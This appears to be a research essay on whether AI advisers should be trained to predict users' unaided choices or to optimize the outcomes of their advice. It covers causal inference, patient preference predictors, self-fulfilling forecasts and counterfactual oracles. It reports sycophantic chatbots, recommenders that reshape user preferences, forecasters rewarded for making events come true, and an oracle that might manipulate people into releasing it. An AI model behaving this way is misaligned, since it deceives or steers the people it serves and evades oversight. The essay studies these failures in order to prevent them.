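# Should an AI adviser predict a person's unaided choice or optimize the results of its advice? Counterfactual and interventional training objectives

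## Background: advice that changes the person advised

An advisory AI gives a person information, a ranking or a recommendation and leaves the decision to that person. Chatbots are the most familiar kind. Half of Americans say they use AI for financial advice, according to the MIT finance professor Taha Choukhmane (quoted in Vereckey, *AI financial advice is surprisingly good*). Recommenders, which pick the posts, videos or products that a user sees, also count, although they seldom present arguments. The social network X, for instance, ranks posts by the predicted probability that the user will engage with them, as the marketing news site PPC Land reported when the company published its code in 2026. Decision aids for professionals are a third kind. For example, a judge in Dane County, Wisconsin, may see a risk score and a recommendation before choosing between cash bail and release on a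 signature.

All of these systems act through a person's decisions, so they have an effect only if they change what that person believes, wants or does. Any such change is influence, whether or not anyone intended it, and its size depends on the baseline, which is whatever we count as the situation without influence. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial with 2,302 people in the UK, most of whom talked to the chatbot GPT-4o for 20 minutes about their health, career or relationships. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of them said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group that chatted with it about hobbies. Everyone in the trial talked to the chatbot, so the gap of 16 points, though large, measures the effect of personal advice relative to another conversation in which the chatbot also made suggestions.

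The bail trial in Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, had a cleaner baseline because it randomized whether the judge saw the algorithm's recommendation. The judge's decision matched the recommendation in about 70% of the cases where the judge didn't see it and about 75.5% of those where the judge did, but the judge's error rate hardly changed.

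Advice can also alter attitudes. Stanford University (2026) reported on a study in *Science* in which chatbots affirmed users who asked about personal conflicts, even users who described harmful or illegal behavior. The users became more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, yet they preferred the agreeable chatbot. In a healthcare experiment, *Directional AI Advice* (2026), patients with access to a chatbot were less satisfied with their care and less inclined to comply with medical advice. The paper attributes the direction of these changes to defensive guardrails from the chatbot's training. These effects may or may not amount to manipulation, which is influence by means the user would object to, such as deceiving them or exploiting a weakness. Much influence, such as a clear explanation, doesn't use such means.

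### How developers train an adviser

A policy is the rule by which a system turns what it knows into what it does. It usually gives probabilities: in situation $s$, take action $a$ with probability $\pi(a \mid s)$. A reward is a number that scores the action, and reinforcement learning is a family of methods that adjust the policy, by trial and error, so as to collect more reward. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with a thermostat. The situation is the room's temperature, the action is to turn the heater on or off, and the reward is 1 whenever the room is within two degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. At first the thermostat switches at random. After many rounds it heats the room when it is cold and stops when it is warm. In symbols, training looks for the policy that achieves

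$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{t} \gamma^{t}\, r(s_t, a_t)\Big],$$

the highest expected total of rewards $r$ over the time steps $t$, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count.

There is no direct way to measure how good advice is, so developers of chatbots use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert breaks into three steps. First, they train a language model to answer questions. Second, they collect people's preferences between alternative answers and train another model, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Third, they adjust the language model so that the reward model scores its answers highly. In the standard version, an episode consists of one prompt and one answer, and the answer doesn't affect which prompt comes next. This setup leaves out any change in a user over a long conversation. People's reactions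 to an answer still affect training, however, because they judge the answer after reading it.

Companies can also base the reward directly on user feedback. In April 2025 OpenAI added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with several other changes, and released a model that flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. The small group of users who tried the model before release had seemed to like it, but OpenAI began withdrawing it within days of the release. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that user feedback can favor agreeable answers and that the changes together had weakened the reward signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

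Much training relies on logged data rather than live trial and error. The logs record what a system knew, what it said or showed, and what the user then did or reported. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a video recommender trained this way, where one change to the training method raised watch time by 0.85%. The designers assumed that a recommendation affects the user's later state. As the survey points out, the experiment did not isolate that effect, so it is unclear whether viewers' tastes had changed or the system had just shown them better videos.

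A thermostat can change a room's temperature without changing its 70°F target, but an adviser can change the user, who supplies the standard for its advice. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) observe that existing training methods model a person's preferences as a single fixed reward function. When a recommender is rewarded for clicks, each click comes from the user as they are at that moment, including any changes the recommender has already caused in them.

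### A savings adviser and its causal graph

In a hypothetical case, a user has money to put away and can choose between an investment fund, which may gain or lose value, and a fixed-rate account. A savings adviser knows some facts about the user and either stays silent, explains the fund accurately, or hypes it.

A causal graph of this case has a node for each variable and an arrow from one variable to another wherever the first helps determine the second. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee, 2026) says that the second variable "listens to" the first. Arrows run from the user's circumstances to the advice, because the adviser takes them into account, and to the choice. The advice affects the user's beliefs and preferences, which affect the choice. The choice and the market both affect the result, which affects the user's rating of the adviser. The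 preferences also affect the rating directly, because a person who has come to enjoy risk will rate a risky result higher. The advice can therefore raise the rating by improving the result or by making the user easier to please. Graphical tests can find such routes once the graph also marks what the adviser decides and what it is rewarded for.

Graphs also distinguish observing the advice from setting it. Suppose records show how often users bought the fund after hearing hype, written $P(D = \text{fund} \mid A = \text{hype})$, where $A$ is the advice and $D$ the decision. If the old adviser hyped the fund mainly to people who already liked risk, that figure is a poor guide to how hype would affect everyone else. The probability that users would buy the fund if all of them heard hype is $P(D = \text{fund} \mid do(A = \text{hype}))$. The $do()$ means that something outside the system sets the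 advice. This removes the old rule for choosing the advice, along with the arrows into $A$, and leaves every other mechanism unchanged.

The treatment with better recorded results can be the worse one to give everyone. In an example from Bareinboim and colleagues, a clinic gives treatment 0 to the oldest fifth of its patients and treatment 1 to the rest. Only fairly young patients recover, and the age cutoff for recovery is lower under treatment 1. With one set of numbers that fits their model, nobody in the clinic's records recovers on treatment 0, while 25% recover on treatment 1. Yet 40% of all patients would recover if everyone received treatment 0, compared with only 20% if everyone received treatment 1. Treatment 0 looks worse in the records because the clinic gave it only to patients who were too old to recover on either treatment.

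Potential outcomes express the same ideas for one person at a time. Ben-Michael and colleagues write $D(1)$ for the decision a judge would make with the algorithm's recommendation and $D(0)$ for the decision the same judge would make in the same case without it. Both are defined for every case, but only one happens. For the savings adviser, $D(0)$ is the user's unaided choice and $D(1)$ is the choice with advice. Because there are two kinds of advice, $D(1)$ splits into $D(\text{explain})$ and $D(\text{hype})$.

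Withholding a recommendation can also affect a person's choice. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) distinguishes the choice people make when an algorithm gives no recommendation in a particular case from the choice they would make if no algorithm existed. A manager who knows that the software usually makes a recommendation may infer something from its absence, or consider the case more carefully.

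### Three levels of causal question

The computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018) and elsewhere. Here is how they apply to the savings adviser.

| Level | Question | Savings adviser | Notation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Association (seeing) | What is? | Of the users who heard the explanation, how many bought the fund? | $P(D \mid A = \text{explain})$ |
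| Intervention (doing) | What if we act? | How many would buy it if the adviser explained it to everyone? | $P(D \mid do(A = \text{explain}))$ |
| Counterfactual (imagining) | What would have happened otherwise? | This user heard the explanation and bought the fund. Would they have bought it anyway? | $P(D(0) \mid A = \text{explain},\ D = \text{fund})$ |

Pearl puts counterfactuals at the top because a model that can answer them can also answer the other two kinds of question. *Exogenous Isomorphism for Counterfactual Identifiability* (2025) restates the causal hierarchy theorem, which says that even complete knowledge at a lower level does not in general settle the questions above it.

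Suppose a perfect experiment on a huge number of users finds that 40% buy the fund when the adviser is silent and 70% when it explains. Those two rates answer the question at the middle level, but they don't determine the chance that a user who heard the explanation and bought would have bought without it. If the explanation only ever drew people towards the fund, all of the 40% who would have bought unaided are among the 70%, and the chance is four in seven. But an honest account of the risks may also have put people off. If it put off as many as the figures allow, 30% of all users, then only 10% would buy both ways, and the chance falls to one in seven. More data from the same experiment would not narrow that range, because no user can be observed both with and without the explanation.

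*A Distributional Perspective on Pearl's Causal Hierarchy* (2026) describes moving up the hierarchy in these terms, from each potential outcome taken alone to the joint pattern of outcomes for the same person. With an extra assumption, the separate outcomes can determine the joint pattern. McLaughlin and Spiess assume that a recommendation never pushes anyone away from the option it recommends, which would give four in seven here. This is reasonable when a manager gets a plain "hire" or "do not hire", but much less reasonable when the advice is an explanation that covers a fund's drawbacks.

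### Two targets for training

The interventional target is a training objective defined by what happens after the advice, including its effects on the user:

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,Y(a) \mid x\,\big].$$

Here $x$ is what the adviser knows, $a$ is what it says, and $Y(a)$ is the result measured after the user hears $a$ and reacts to it, such as a rating, a profit or a state of health. Because the adviser sets $a$, the quantity is the same as $\mathbb{E}[Y \mid do(A=a), x]$. McLaughlin and Spiess give a formula of this type for recommendation software. They contrast it with common practice, in which designers work out the best decision and recommend it without allowing for how people depart from recommendations. In a review they cite of 53 articles comparing people alone, algorithms alone and people with algorithms, the people with algorithms did best in only 16.

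The counterfactual target is a training objective defined by what the user would choose or value if the adviser had not influenced them:

$$\max_{a}\ \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathrm{score}(a;\, U_0) \mid x\,\big].$$

$U_0$ is the user as they would be if the adviser stayed silent, including the choice they would make and the preferences they would have. The score can take two forms. In the choice version, the adviser's output is a guess at $D(0)$, which scores 1 if right and 0 if wrong. In the value version, the user hears the advice and acts on it, and the score measures how good the result is by the preferences they would have had without the advice.

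The names of the targets do not match Pearl's levels exactly. For a new user who has heard no advice, the unaided choice is an interventional question, on Pearl's middle level, because the adviser can choose to stay silent. Once the user has heard the advice, it becomes a counterfactual question, on the top level. The value version is on the top level from the start, because it combines a result of giving advice with the preferences the user would have formed without it.

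### Where the targets disagree

The rest of the savings example is a table of invented averages over many similar users. Ratings are out of 5 and the value in the last row is out of 100.

| | Silence | Accurate explanation | Hype |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share choosing the fund | 40% | 70% | 90% |
| Rating at once | 3.0 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Rating after a year | 3.0 | 3.9 | 4.3 |
| Value of the result by unaided preferences | 50 | 57 | 42 |

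These numbers could arise if the explanation helps some users see that the fund suits them, while hype also sells it to people who would have hated the risk if left alone. Hype would also make these people keener on risk, and part of that change would last. When they rated the adviser a year later, they would be judging by a taste for risk that the adviser gave them.

If a developer uses the interventional target with the immediate rating as $Y$, training selects hype, which beats the explanation by 0.8 points. If the rating is collected a year later, hype still wins, by 0.4 points. The value version of the counterfactual target selects the explanation, at 57, and ranks hype last, 8 points below saying nothing. A developer could collect both the immediate and the one-year ratings with a simple survey. The figures in the last row are harder to obtain, because people who have received the explanation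 or the hype no longer have the preferences that the row refers to.

Without advice, 40% of these users would choose the fund and 60% the fixed-rate account. Under the choice version, an adviser that can't tell these users apart should therefore predict "fixed-rate account" for each of them, which is right 60% of the time but isn't among the table's columns. The two versions of the counterfactual target therefore also differ, since the other version selects an explanation after which 70% of users buy the fund.

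## Predicting what the user would choose unaided

A developer who wants an adviser to respect people's own choices still has to decide which choices count. The choice and value versions of the counterfactual target are both based on the user as they would be if the adviser said nothing, including their mistakes. A third, informed version predicts what the user would choose if they knew the relevant facts and nobody had manipulated them. This stretches the definition of the target, because informing people also influences them. Like the other two versions, it doesn't use people's reactions to the advice as the standard.

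### Three versions and the savings adviser

All the users in the savings example look the same to the adviser. If we treat the choices they make after the accurate explanation as their informed choices, each of the three versions leads to a different kind of advice.

| Version | What training maximizes | Advice it selects |
|---|---|---|
| Choice | $P(D(0) = a \mid x)$ | "Choose the fixed-rate account", right for 60% of users |
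| Value | $\mathbb{E}[V_0(R(a)) \mid x]$ | The accurate explanation, with a result worth 57 |
| Informed | $P(D(\text{informed}) = a \mid x)$ | "Choose the fund", right for 70% of users |

Here $R(a)$ is the result after the user hears $a$ and acts, and $V_0$ is the value of that result according to the user's unaided preferences.

If the adviser could predict each user's choice perfectly, the choice version would have it recommend the fund to the 40% who would have bought it anyway and the account to everyone else. Nobody would choose differently, and the average result would be worth 50, the same as with no advice. Because the adviser can't tell users apart, it recommends the account to all of them. Some who would have bought the fund may defer to that recommendation, so a target meant to leave choices unchanged can change them. Training doesn't correct this because the score compares the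 recommendation with what the user would have done without advice, not with what they do after hearing it.

The value version only works if the preferences are about results rather than products. A user may prefer fixed-rate accounts because they wrongly believe that such accounts always keep pace with inflation. If $V_0$ included that preference, an explanation that corrected the belief would score badly because it changed the user's mind. $V_0$ has to represent what the user wants from their savings, such as a deposit for a house in ten years without worrying about the money in the meantime. Preferences about results are not always easy to separate from mistaken beliefs about products, since a dislike of risk can itself rest on a false belief about how often funds fail.

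The value version also doesn't rule out lying. Suppose exaggerating the fund's risks would deter some users who overestimate their own nerve, raising the average value of the results to 59. Training would then select the exaggeration over the honest explanation, which scores 57, unless $V_0$ also counted being deceived as a bad result. This version removes the reward for changing what users want, but the adviser can still be rewarded for changing their beliefs, whether the new beliefs are true or false.

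Under the informed version, the adviser recommends the fund to everyone and is wrong about 30% of them. Those people would do better with the explanation, because they know things about their finances and temperament that the adviser doesn't, and could use the explanation to work out that the fund is not for them.

### When the unaided choice is really counterfactual

Although the target is called counterfactual, the unaided choice of a user who will open the savings app tomorrow is an interventional quantity, $P(D = \text{fund} \mid do(A = \text{silence}), x)$. A developer can estimate it by switching the adviser off for a random group of users and measuring the share who buy the fund, which is 40% in this example.

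Once a user has heard the explanation and bought the fund, what they would have chosen unaided becomes a counterfactual question in the technical sense. The 40% figure no longer applies to them, because the purchase is evidence about what kind of user they are. So although the developer can train and test a predictor of unaided choices on the group that got no advice, they can't use the same data to tell a particular user whether the advice changed their mind.

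A future user's informed choice is also an interventional quantity, although nobody could completely carry out the intervention, which is to give the person every relevant fact and make sure they have taken it all in.

### The case for the target and the main objection

The argument for training an adviser on unaided choices or preferences has three premises:

1. A competent adult's own judgment should settle decisions about their own life, even when other people think it unwise.
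2. An adviser should not earn reward by steering the person it advises.
3. Comparing two pieces of advice requires a standard that neither of them can change.

The widely accepted principle of autonomy forbids an adviser from overriding a person's decision, but it doesn't require the adviser to agree with that decision. Asking for advice is usually itself an unaided choice to hear something the person doesn't already know.

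Within a single session, the choice version gives the adviser no incentive to steer the user. The message $a$ can't change $D(0)$, what the user would have done without advice, so the adviser can raise its score only by guessing better. Over several sessions, whether this holds depends on the baseline. Suppose hype today leaves 90% of users so keen on the fund that they would buy it next month with no further advice. If the developer measures the unaided choice afresh each month, the adviser's guess will then be right 90% of the time instead of 60%, so the adviser gains by making its users more predictable.

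I think the need for a fixed standard is the hardest premise to reject. Without one, hype earns a rating of 4.3 out of 5 from people whose taste for risk it created. But a fixed standard also preserves whatever was wrong with the user at the start. Carroll and colleagues describe a therapy chatbot whose developers learn the preferences of a user, Charlie, and then train it over long simulated conversations to satisfy them. If Charlie begins by endorsing unhealthy patterns of thought, the chatbot may encourage them, even if he would have questioned them later. Scoring by the preferences Charlie would have developed without the chatbot would help in that case. It would not help someone who would never have questioned those patterns alone, and that person has the most to gain from therapy.

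In the savings example, an adviser that perfectly predicts users' unaided choices doesn't improve their results. It misses the 7 points that an accurate explanation would add, because the users who gain from the explanation are the ones whose unaided choice was a mistake. Advice that has no influence on a person can't teach them anything, though it can save them effort, for instance by filling in a form the way they would have.

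### Is the informed choice a better standard?

One reply is that respecting people means respecting the choice they would make if they understood their situation, not their factual errors. Philosophers have developed a similar idea in ideal-adviser theories, which define a person's good by what a better-informed version of that person would want.

In a well-known example from Peter Railton's *Moral Realism* (1986), a traveler called Lonnie feels ill in a foreign country and craves milk, which reminds him of home. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. A fully informed Lonnie would want the actual Lonnie to want clear fluids instead, and for Railton this is what makes clear fluids good for him. This standard corrects Lonnie's mistake but is still based on what he would want for himself if he were fully informed.

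Railton's test concerns what the informed self would want for the actual self, which can differ from what the informed self would choose for itself. A user who understood markets thoroughly might hold the fund through a crash. But if that informed user were advising their actual self, who will panic and sell at the bottom, they might well recommend the fixed-rate account. A system trained to predict informed choices could therefore recommend options that suit only informed people.

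David Sobel, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), doubts that a fully informed adviser could reliably compare the lives a person might lead. The adviser must know what each life is like from the inside, and some of that knowledge comes only from experience. But one experience changes how the next one feels. Someone who has already lived a worldly life can't find out what a sheltered life is like for a person who has known nothing else. Sobel considers an adviser who forgets each life before starting the next, but he doubts that the adviser could compare them reliably once all the memories came back. He adds that an adviser who had known far better lives might pity the actual person and conclude that their life was not worth living.

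Connie Rosati argues in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) that what strikes a person as attractive or important depends on their character and capacities. Taking in everything about every possible life would require capacities that few people have, and acquiring them would change the person. The resulting adviser may be so different that the original person has no particular reason to accept its verdict.

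J. David Velleman had raised another difficulty in a 1988 paper on a similar theory by Richard Brandt: the same facts can move people differently depending on how someone presents them. This matters a good deal for training. If 75% of users buy the fund after a complete and accurate briefing that starts with its gains, and 62% buy it after an equally complete and accurate one that starts with its losses, both groups are informed, so "the informed choice" doesn't pick out a single answer. Someone has to choose the order, and whoever does so influences what users decide.

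These objections are much stronger against a theory of the good than against a savings adviser. Comparing whole lives may be impossible, but a few facts about fees, past losses and access to the money cover most of what matters in choosing an account. A developer could define the informed choice as what people choose after a specified briefing, and measure it by giving that briefing to a random group. The developer could not then claim to have found what is truly good for the user, and would be responsible for what the briefing says. Deciding what it should say is harder for decisions such as whether to have a child, where the experience itself may change what the person wants.

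### Patients who cannot decide for themselves

Predicting a person's own choice is most useful when that person can no longer make it. Relatives often have to decide for a patient who has lost capacity, the ability to understand and weigh a medical decision. The 2025 scoping review *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* describes the two standards that guide them. Under substituted judgment, they try to make the choice the patient would have made, while under best interests they pick the option that best promotes the patient's overall well-being. Substituted judgment is close to the choice version of the counterfactual target, and best interests resembles an interventional target with well-being as the result.

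Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide substituted judgment into a "Counterfactual question", about what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances if they had capacity, and a moral claim that others should act on the answer. The question is also counterfactual in the technical sense, because it concerns one particular patient in a condition that no experiment can restore. The division is useful outside medicine too, because a system may correctly predict a choice that there is good reason not to recommend.

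Relatives are not very good at predicting what a patient would choose. Wilkinson and his coauthors cite a systematic review in which relatives misidentified patients' end-of-life preferences in a third or more of cases, and another study in which relatives correctly predicted patients' choices about taking part in research only a little over half the time. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia* (2024) gathers studies in which relatives' agreement with patients ranged from 33% to 100%, with a median of 71%. According to *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024), relatives do only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best.

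The gap between "71%" and "slightly better than chance" may come partly from the mix of cases. Where nearly everyone would want the same treatment, a relative can predict well without knowing anything about the patient, just as the savings adviser is right 60% of the time by saying "fixed-rate account" to everybody. Conversation seems to help. The dementia review includes a 1994 study of 50 pairs in which relatives averaged 67% accuracy, and those who had previously discussed the patient's preferences were markedly more accurate.

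In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical alternative, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* (2026) explains, researchers would first survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and ask which treatments they would want in hypothetical situations. A model fitted to the answers would then use an incapacitated patient's characteristics to estimate the probability that such a person would want a given treatment.

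Critics objected that this treats the patient as a member of a demographic group. Earp and his coauthors responded in 2024 by proposing a personalized version, a language model further trained on material such as the patient's own emails, health records and questionnaire answers. They illustrate the difference with S, a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. A population model might predict that most young women like her would not want tube feeding to continue, while her own writing might indicate that she would.

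Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026), in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, report that an independent prototype reached 70.6% accuracy in early results. Its developers, who include two former critics of the proposal, Starke and Jox, describe this as on par with or better than typical estimates for relatives. Earp's group also cites a model built from interviews (Joon Sung Park and colleagues, 2024) that predicted people's attitudes and preferences outside medicine with about 85% accuracy. That figure is relative to how consistently people repeated their own survey answers two weeks later, so the model got fewer than 85 answers in 100 right.

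All these numbers measure how well a relative or a model predicts the answers that people with capacity give to hypothetical cases. Researchers use hypothetical cases because they can't ask incapacitated patients. Some of those patients die, and those who recover may think differently because of what they have been through. But people's hypothetical answers are an imperfect guide to what they would want if they lost capacity. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (2026) cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably. A model could predict every hypothetical answer correctly and still be wrong about some of these patients.

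Accurate prediction may not be enough. Earp and his coauthors discuss a strict view that a decision made for someone should rest only on the reasons and evidence that person would have used. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (2026) also says that such decisions should reflect the patient's own values and not broad correlations with race, age or income. The same objection applies to a savings adviser that recommends the account because most people in the user's income bracket pick it, even if the user would have picked it too. Training on personal data partly answers this objection, since the data may contain the person's reasons. But it doesn't help a patient who would have wanted their spouse to decide, whatever a computer predicted.

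Substituted judgment also needs an earlier, competent self whose choice others can try to reconstruct. Wilkinson and his coauthors discuss Hannah, a 12-year-old with heart failure who refuses a transplant, although her doctors expect her to die within months without it. They based her on a British girl who later accepted the operation and said at 18 that she was glad to have changed her mind. They conclude that predictions of a child's future preferences can't support substituted judgment the way an adult's past preferences can, though such predictions may inform a judgment about the child's best interests.

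Doctors don't need either standard for adults who do have capacity, because they explain the options and the patient decides. Most people who consult a chatbot can also decide for themselves, so they don't need an adviser to predict their decision.

### What people say they want from AI advice

The PRISM survey asked English-speaking crowdworkers to imagine that they were instructing an AI model how to behave. In *What Do People Actually Want From AI?*, Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale (2026) sorted 1,500 of the written answers, from 75 countries, by the values they mention. Truthfulness was the most common, appearing in 49% of the answers, and every other value appeared in less than a quarter. Some of these respondents wanted the AI to present all sides so that they could form their own opinions.

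People rejected influencing users more often than any other trait, with 18% opposed and only 12 individuals in favor. Many of the opponents wanted the system to "leave the decision to the human". The 18% includes complaints about political and commercial bias, so it overstates the objection to influence itself. But respondents had to think of the issue themselves, and more might have objected if the survey had asked about it.

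In *Autonomy or Guidance*, Wiesenfeld and Nov asked people about four designs for advice on health and finance, some centered on good outcomes and others on the user's freedom to decide. Participants consistently rejected designs that restricted their autonomy. They favored getting only information from an AI, but information and a recommendation from a human expert.

This preference may depend on how the AI presents itself. The blog post *People want recommendations from human experts, but “just the facts” from AI* quotes a passage from the study that cites research in which people were more likely to follow advice from a human than from an AI, but the difference nearly disappeared when the AI seemed human. Wiesenfeld and Nov also observe that many people who say they want to keep control use AI systems that decide for them.

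People who have just used an AI adviser are more open to recommendations. After a bargaining game in *Choose Your Agent* (2026), 107 players said that if they played again they would prefer an adviser that proactively recommended moves, while 47 preferred a delegate that played for them and 37 a coach that responded to their own ideas. The delegate had produced the best results overall, so the players were not simply choosing whatever earned the most.

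In an investment study, *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (2025), 11 participants preferred an assistant that made recommendations and 10 preferred one that commented on their reasoning. With the second assistant, users wrote down their plan before they got any feedback. This plan is close to their unaided choice, and using feedback to improve it seems to me better than repeating it to them.

There is also some direct evidence against advice that merely agrees. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) asked people which of three AI advisers they would consult about a dilemma. They picked the one that shared their reasons but reached a different decision in 40% of cases, the one that shared both their reasons and their decision in 31%, and the one that shared only their decision in 29%. The paper suggests that people may want to hear an alternative defended with values they already hold.

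People's opinion of an adviser is a poor guide to its influence. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Cheung, 2026), participants decided on a donation after talking to a chatbot, talking to another person or receiving no advice. They judged the chatbots more trustworthy, more convincing and more sycophantic than the human advisers, but donation decisions did not differ between the three conditions. Advice could still have led some people to give more and others to give less, since comparing groups can't reveal changes that cancel out.

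## Forecasts that change what they forecast

Advisers often give forecasts, which people also act on. Suppose the savings adviser tells users how likely they are to have the deposit for a house within ten years. Saving $400 a month gets 80% of users there, and saving $200 gets 30% there. When nobody hears a forecast, 20% of users save the larger amount, and 40% of all users reach the deposit. If the adviser announces "40%" to everyone, the figure alarms many of them, and 60% save $400. As a result, 60% of all users reach the deposit, so the 40% forecast is accurate only if users don't hear it.

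A forecast is self-defeating when people's reaction to it makes it wrong. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) gives the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads policymakers to impose social distancing, which prevents many of the cases. A forecast is self-fulfilling when people's reaction makes it true. *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) describes a hypothetical system that predicts a company's stock will be worthless in a week. If people trust the system enough, the company goes bankrupt and the system receives the highest score for accuracy.

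Let $p$ be the forecast and $f(p)$ the actual chance of the event once people have read $p$. A forecast is self-consistent if $f(p) = p$. If a forecast of $p$ leads a fraction $1-p$ of the savers to save $400, then $f(p) = 0.3 + 0.5(1-p)$, and the only self-consistent forecast is about 53%. Other situations have several self-consistent forecasts, or none.

### How accuracy can reward a convenient forecast

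A proper scoring rule is a way of scoring forecasts under which honesty pays best on average, provided that the forecast can't affect the event. Squared error is a common one. If the forecast is $p$ and the true chance is $q$, the expected penalty is

$$(p-q)^2 + q(1-q).$$

The first term measures the forecaster's mistake and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. Normally a forecaster can reduce only the first term. But if the forecast affects $q$, the forecaster can also reduce the second, by making the event more predictable.

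Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, illustrate this with a newspaper's AI that predicts whether there will be a run on a bank. Readers use the prediction to decide whether to withdraw their money. In the paper's formula for their reaction, forecasts of 10%, 60% and 90% are all self-consistent. Applying squared error to that formula gives these penalties:

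| Forecast of a run | Actual chance after publication | Expected penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

Forecasting that a run is certain gets the lowest penalty, even though the run would not be quite certain. This forecast makes a run far more likely than a forecast of 10% would. Training on this score would favor it simply because near-certain events are easy to predict.

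This problem extends beyond one formula. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that, under fairly mild assumptions about how people react, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent unless it gives some outcome a probability of exactly zero. In their simulations of 948 random situations with five possible outcomes each, the straight-line distance between the best-scoring list of probabilities and the actual one was 0.10 on average. For yes-or-no questions, a specially designed scoring rule can make the error as small as one likes, but it must attach vastly higher stakes to some probabilities than to others. No proper scoring rule can do this for questions with three or more outcomes.

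A system has this incentive only if its score depends on events that its own answers could have affected. Everitt and colleagues point out that ordinary supervised learning uses correct answers collected independently of the system's output, so the system gains nothing by influencing them. The incentive arises when a developer publishes forecasts, waits to see what happens and trains the system on the outcomes, because the training target is then interventional, with accuracy as the result being optimized.

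### Training only on answers that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose a counterfactual target for forecasts. An oracle, in this literature, is an AI whose only action is to answer questions. Their concern was that a very capable oracle might use its answers to manipulate people into releasing it. The counterfactual oracle works as follows:

1. Someone asks about a quantity $F$ that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit.
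2. The oracle produces an answer, $o$.
3. With some small probability, an erasure event $E$ occurs and nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits, measures $F$ and scores the answer against it.
4. Otherwise, the oracle shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.

The reward is $I_E\,S(F,o)$, where $S$ is a proper scoring rule and $I_E$ is 1 if the answer is erased before anyone reads it and 0 otherwise. The oracle therefore does best by answering $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E]$, the expected value of $F$ given that nobody reads the answer. Because only unread answers can earn a reward, the oracle gains nothing by steering its readers. Everitt and colleagues draw this as two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the second, so no path runs from the answer through its readers to the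 reward.

In a simulation, Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. Without a published prediction, these profits ranged from 0 to 25. Publishing a prediction changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. If a company would have made 6 and the network predicted 6, the company instead made 4.2 + 3.6 = 7.8.

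The network learned only from erased cases, and its mean squared error fell to zero in those cases but not in the ones where people read the prediction. Under the simulation's formula, even a perfectly trained oracle is wrong by 30% of the undisturbed profit whenever anyone reads its answer, for a mean squared error of about 19 if the questions cover all the companies equally. The self-consistent forecast for the company above is 10.5, well over both 6 and 7.8.

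The design requires that nobody put the same question to a second oracle after an erasure, because the first would then be predicting a world in which people read the second one's answer. The outcome must also be measurable in the erased cases. If the question is whether a medical treatment will work, someone has to try the treatment even though nobody has read the forecast. Each erasure also deprives a person of advice, although it leaves a record of what happens without advice.

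*Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which erasures happen only inside the system's planning model. Nobody loses an answer this way, but the forecasts are only as good as the system's model of a world without those forecasts. The paper also points out that people who ask about future risks want self-defeating forecasts. For example, a saver who hears "40%" and doubles their saving has used the forecast well.

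Scientist AI, a design for a system that makes predictions but has no goals of its own, uses the same device. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) develops the design. In the 2025 version, the user includes the erasure in the question by asking how likely an event is if the answer has no effect on the world, for instance because someone deletes it at once. A second copy of the system can then judge whether showing people the answer would be harmful. The assumption that the answer has no effect must be compatible with what the system already knows. If the system gives that assumption a probability of zero, the conditional probability is zero divided by zero, and training can't favor one answer over another.

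### Does the answer describe the wrong world?

Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, objects that people who ask a question know they will read the answer, so the assumption that they never learn it is false from the start. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, the counterfactual answer "describes the wrong world".

How much this matters depends on what the person wants the number for. Savers wondering whether to change their habits need to know how often people succeed without a warning, and 40% is a fair answer. But a couple deciding whether to have a child before or after they buy a house need to know how likely they are to have the deposit. For them 40% is too low, because users who read that forecast succeed 60% of the time.

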